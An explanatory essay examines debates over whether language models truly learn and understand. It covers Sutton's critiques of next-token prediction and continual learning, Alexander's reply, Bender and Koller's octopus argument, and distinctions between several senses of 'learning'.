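Sutton extended the concession in a 2026 talk. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, in which a system produces different options, tests them and keeps what works. Ordinary generative AI produces variety but cannot tell which new ideas are good, so the good ones are lost. Predictors that outplay their human sources fit this description, since they do so by favouring moves that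 many players already agree on. But Sutton also listed AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and the coding tool Claude Code among systems capable of true discovery. Claude Code runs on a pretrained language model, and the evaluation comes from running the code. In this form, his objection is to using a language model without testing its output.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* provides some evidence about the first step, variation. Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without step-by-step reasoning produced similar ideas, while reasoning models produced more varied ones. Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which can make a model's solutions to mathematics problems less varied, so writing out alternatives before choosing an idea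 may matter more here than the training method. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that an effect doesn't exist, which people do more freely.

### Being told the answer

An answer key defines a right thing to say, so Sutton needs a separate argument against supervised training. The example in the Sequoia Capital interview is a pupil who learns that the capital of France is Paris. The pupil hears the word, but nobody supplies the muscle movements for saying it. Javed adds that nobody could supply them, because the same movements would produce a different sound in another person's mouth.

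The example shows that children must learn to speak partly by trial and error, but the pupil still learned the fact by being told. A language model outputs words directly, and its training targets are also words, so it doesn't have to learn which muscle movements produce them. Whether animals learn this way also doesn't settle whether a machine can. Sutton says animal learning is a source of inspiration for AI rather than a constraint on it.

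Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's theory of what sets human learning apart. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes so many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could reason them all out alone. Each generation has to start by imitating its elders and can then make small changes. Sutton agreed but called such learning a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction, which humans share with other animals. The two disagreed mostly about what they wanted to explain. Sutton thinks that researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, while Patel wants to know why people, unlike squirrels, can make semiconductors.

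In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), a response to the interview, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questions whether animals fit Sutton's description either. According to the summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, evolution acts as an outer loop that shapes animals' brains before birth, so they don't learn everything from their own experience. Developers have no such loop and are building something more like ghosts than animals, although Karpathy thinks they should make models more animal-like over time. On this view, pretraining on human text gives a model some of what evolution gives a newborn animal.

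### Learning after training ends

Patel answered Sutton's third premise by pointing out that a language model will predict what a user is likely to say next if asked. Sutton replied that this isn't a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model won't adjust when the user says something else. Patel gave the counterexample of a model that starts a mathematics problem one way, writes that the approach is wrong and begins again.

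During a conversation, a model's parameters stay fixed, but its input grows with every message, and the output depends on all of that input. If a user explains that people at her office call their Monday meeting "the kettle", the model can use the name correctly in its next reply. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three kinds of memory that people tend to confuse in such cases. Parametric memory is in the weights and doesn't change in ordinary use. Contextual memory is the current input. External memory consists of notes, profiles or documents that the software stores elsewhere and can add to a later prompt. The meeting's name is in contextual memory, and it is lost after the conversation unless the software also saves it externally.

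Javed accepts that context changes a model's state, but says that the model learned during training how to respond to such changes. Sutton is concerned with how the model forms its concepts in its weights, which now happens only once. Javed gives the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. A sentence in a prompt describing that method couldn't replace the practice.

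There are already exceptions. According to Javed, the coding company Cursor uses data from many users to update the weights of its autocomplete model, and apparently of another model. Javed wants each user to be able to teach their own copy instead. This is difficult because updating a model on one example at a time damages what it already knows, much as learning new facts did in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

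Sutton considers this forgetting curable and describes two parts of the cure:

- **Separate step sizes.** Each weight gets its own learning rate, which the system also learns. Most weights barely move, so a new example changes only the ones that should change.
- **Continual backpropagation.** Ordinary training starts from random weights and gradually uses up that variety. This method keeps adding new units with random weights, and further training determines which of them are useful.

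Javed doubts developers could simply apply these methods to an existing model, and expects they would have to train one from scratch. Sutton hopes to have a much better form of continual learning within a couple of years.

So the third premise is mostly true of today's chatbots, but not because of next-token prediction. A developer could keep training a model to predict the text of each new conversation. Reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem by itself either. AlphaGo's network didn't change during its match against Lee Sedol, although Sutton counts AlphaGo as a system capable of discovery.

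### From the training objective to the mind

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that dismissing language models as "just" next-token predictors confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction | Companies, which design models for profit |
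| Learning process | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| Result | Thoughts, such as the steps of a calculation | Internal computations |

The second row relies on predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts when a prediction is wrong. Evolution shaped the human brain for reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about having children. Alexander argues that, similarly, a model trained on next-token prediction needn't solve a sum by recalling which tokens tend to appear together.

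Alexander's main example is a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents the relevant quantities as positions on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates these curves to compare them. The task is next-token prediction, but the method is very different from looking up word frequencies in a table.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the objective alone that a model can only do something shallow, but it doesn't show that the model does something deep. The taxi-route model of Vafa and colleagues predicted well with a patchy representation of the world, so researchers have to look inside each model to find out what it does. The objective can also affect a model's behavior, much as people still crave sugar for evolutionary reasons. A large language model may repeat a popular misconception because repeating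 it lowered the loss during training.

The analogy is also weaker at the point that matters most to Sutton, because a person's next sensation often depends on what the person just did. A child who pushes a cup and sees it fall can learn what pushing does. In pretraining, nothing the model outputs affects the next token. Brains also learn from reward, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that temporal difference learning, a reinforcement-learning method that Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s, turned out to match the brain's dopamine system. Alexander and Sutton can both be right, because Alexander's argument is about what training can build and Sutton's is about where the training signal comes from.

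Lin makes a related point about the system around a model. GeneGPT, which let a language model query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model still predicted one token at a time, but some of those tokens formed database queries, whose results came back as new input. So the training objective is also a poor guide to what a finished product can do.

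### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because text is only form, the observable part of language. They define meaning as a set of pairs $(e,i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is what the speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. Understanding an expression means working out $i$ from $e$, but training on text supplies many examples of $e$ and none of $i$.

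"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict B's replies, so it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can reply with a vague compliment, and A will read meaning into it. Then A says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so Bender and Koller say it can't give useful advice. They asked GPT-2 a similar question, and it didn't give useful advice either.

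Later language models can answer the question about the bear, partly because the web contains plenty of advice about bears, while the octopus had only the conversations of two islanders who had never discussed them. Bender and Koller could reply that good advice still isn't understanding, because the reader supplies the meaning, as A did with the compliment. But if no answer could count as understanding, the octopus's failure with the bear isn't evidence for their argument, which then depends on the definition of meaning.

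Other replies question that definition. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model could learn from text. The argument is convincing for a word like "justice", which nobody learns by having it pointed out, but less so for "red".

William Merrill and colleagues (2021) analyzed part of the dispute mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They considered a learner that can find out from text whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, for example from a line of code that checks whether they match. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can reproduce the relations of meaning between expressions, but if values depend on context, as the value of "she" does,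 this can be impossible to compute. So text alone can be enough for some languages, but there is no general guarantee.

Othello-GPT learned an internal representation of the board from tokens that had no connection to a physical one. But if every square trades places with the one diagonally opposite through the centre, every legal game remains legal, so the lists of moves cannot determine which token belongs to which of two opposite corners. The form of a text can therefore teach a model the structure of a subject while leaving open how that structure maps onto the world. English has far fewer symmetries of this kind, so it leaves less open.

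The octopus argument also applies to supervised question-answering training, because reference answers are text too. An answer key for the islanders' messages would give the octopus more form to study. But Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn meaning from text together with other data, such as images. Many developers now train on such data, so the argument doesn't directly apply to their models.

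Lin suggests separating two kinds of understanding. Functional understanding is the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, and current models have a good deal of it, within limits. Human-like understanding also involves a body and lived experience, which current models lack. This distinction makes clear which kind of understanding a test can measure, though it doesn't refute Bender and Koller.

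### Four senses of learning

The people in these disputes use "learning" for at least four different things.

| Sense of "learning" | Next-token prediction | Supervised question-answering training | Reinforcement learning from checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving at a task with data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acquiring structure that transfers to new problems | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
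| Learning from the results of one's own actions | No | No | Yes, during training |
| Continuing to learn in use | Not as usually deployed | Not as usually deployed | Not as usually deployed |

In computer science, learning usually means improving with data. Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) says that a program learns from experience if its performance at a task improves with that experience. A fixed collection of text counts as experience under this definition, so all three methods qualify. A program that memorises its training examples and is tested on the same ones also qualifies, which is why many people want a stricter definition.

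Whether a model learns structure that transfers depends more on the data, and on what the model can already do, than on the training objective. Models trained on next-token prediction formed a usable representation of the board from random Othello games but no coherent map from the shortest taxi routes, and supervised training has had similarly mixed results. Sutton is more pessimistic. He told Patel that nothing in gradient descent favours solutions that generalise well, and that when a model does generalise, it is because researchers adjusted things until it did. The small-model experiments only partly support this. Lin, Zhang and Xu changed only which tokens they scored, and one version learned a rule that the other missed. Their choice was a human adjustment, as Sutton would point out, but it didn't give the model the rule.

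The objectives differ most clearly in how the model learns from its own actions. Patel described next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, because the model makes a guess, then finds out whether it was right. A follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), develops this into the claim that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous. The mathematics partly supports Patel, since the gradient of cross-entropy equals that of a suitable reward for a single token. But in next-token prediction, the next input is the real text whatever the model guesses, so a wrong guess never affects what the model sees next. In reinforcement learning from checkable answers, a bad first step stays in the context, and the model has to continue from there.

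The results of an action can be as simple as a mark for a final answer or as varied as the responses of a computer system. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* reported that a model from Induction Labs, trained on experience it had discovered for itself, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on unfamiliar tasks in a computer terminal. Such training is closer to what Sutton has in mind than training on mathematics problems with an answer key.

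Sutton uses "learning" mainly for the last two senses together, while most machine-learning researchers would accept the first, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means. The rest is about Sutton's prediction that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake those that start from human text. AlphaZero, which learned only from playing itself, overtook the version of AlphaGo that had started with human games in the same way. In the follow-up essay, Patel compares pretraining to fossil fuels, a necessary intermediate step toward something better. He and Sutton agree that most future learning should come from experience, but disagree about whether a model that has first learned to predict what people write is a good starting point.
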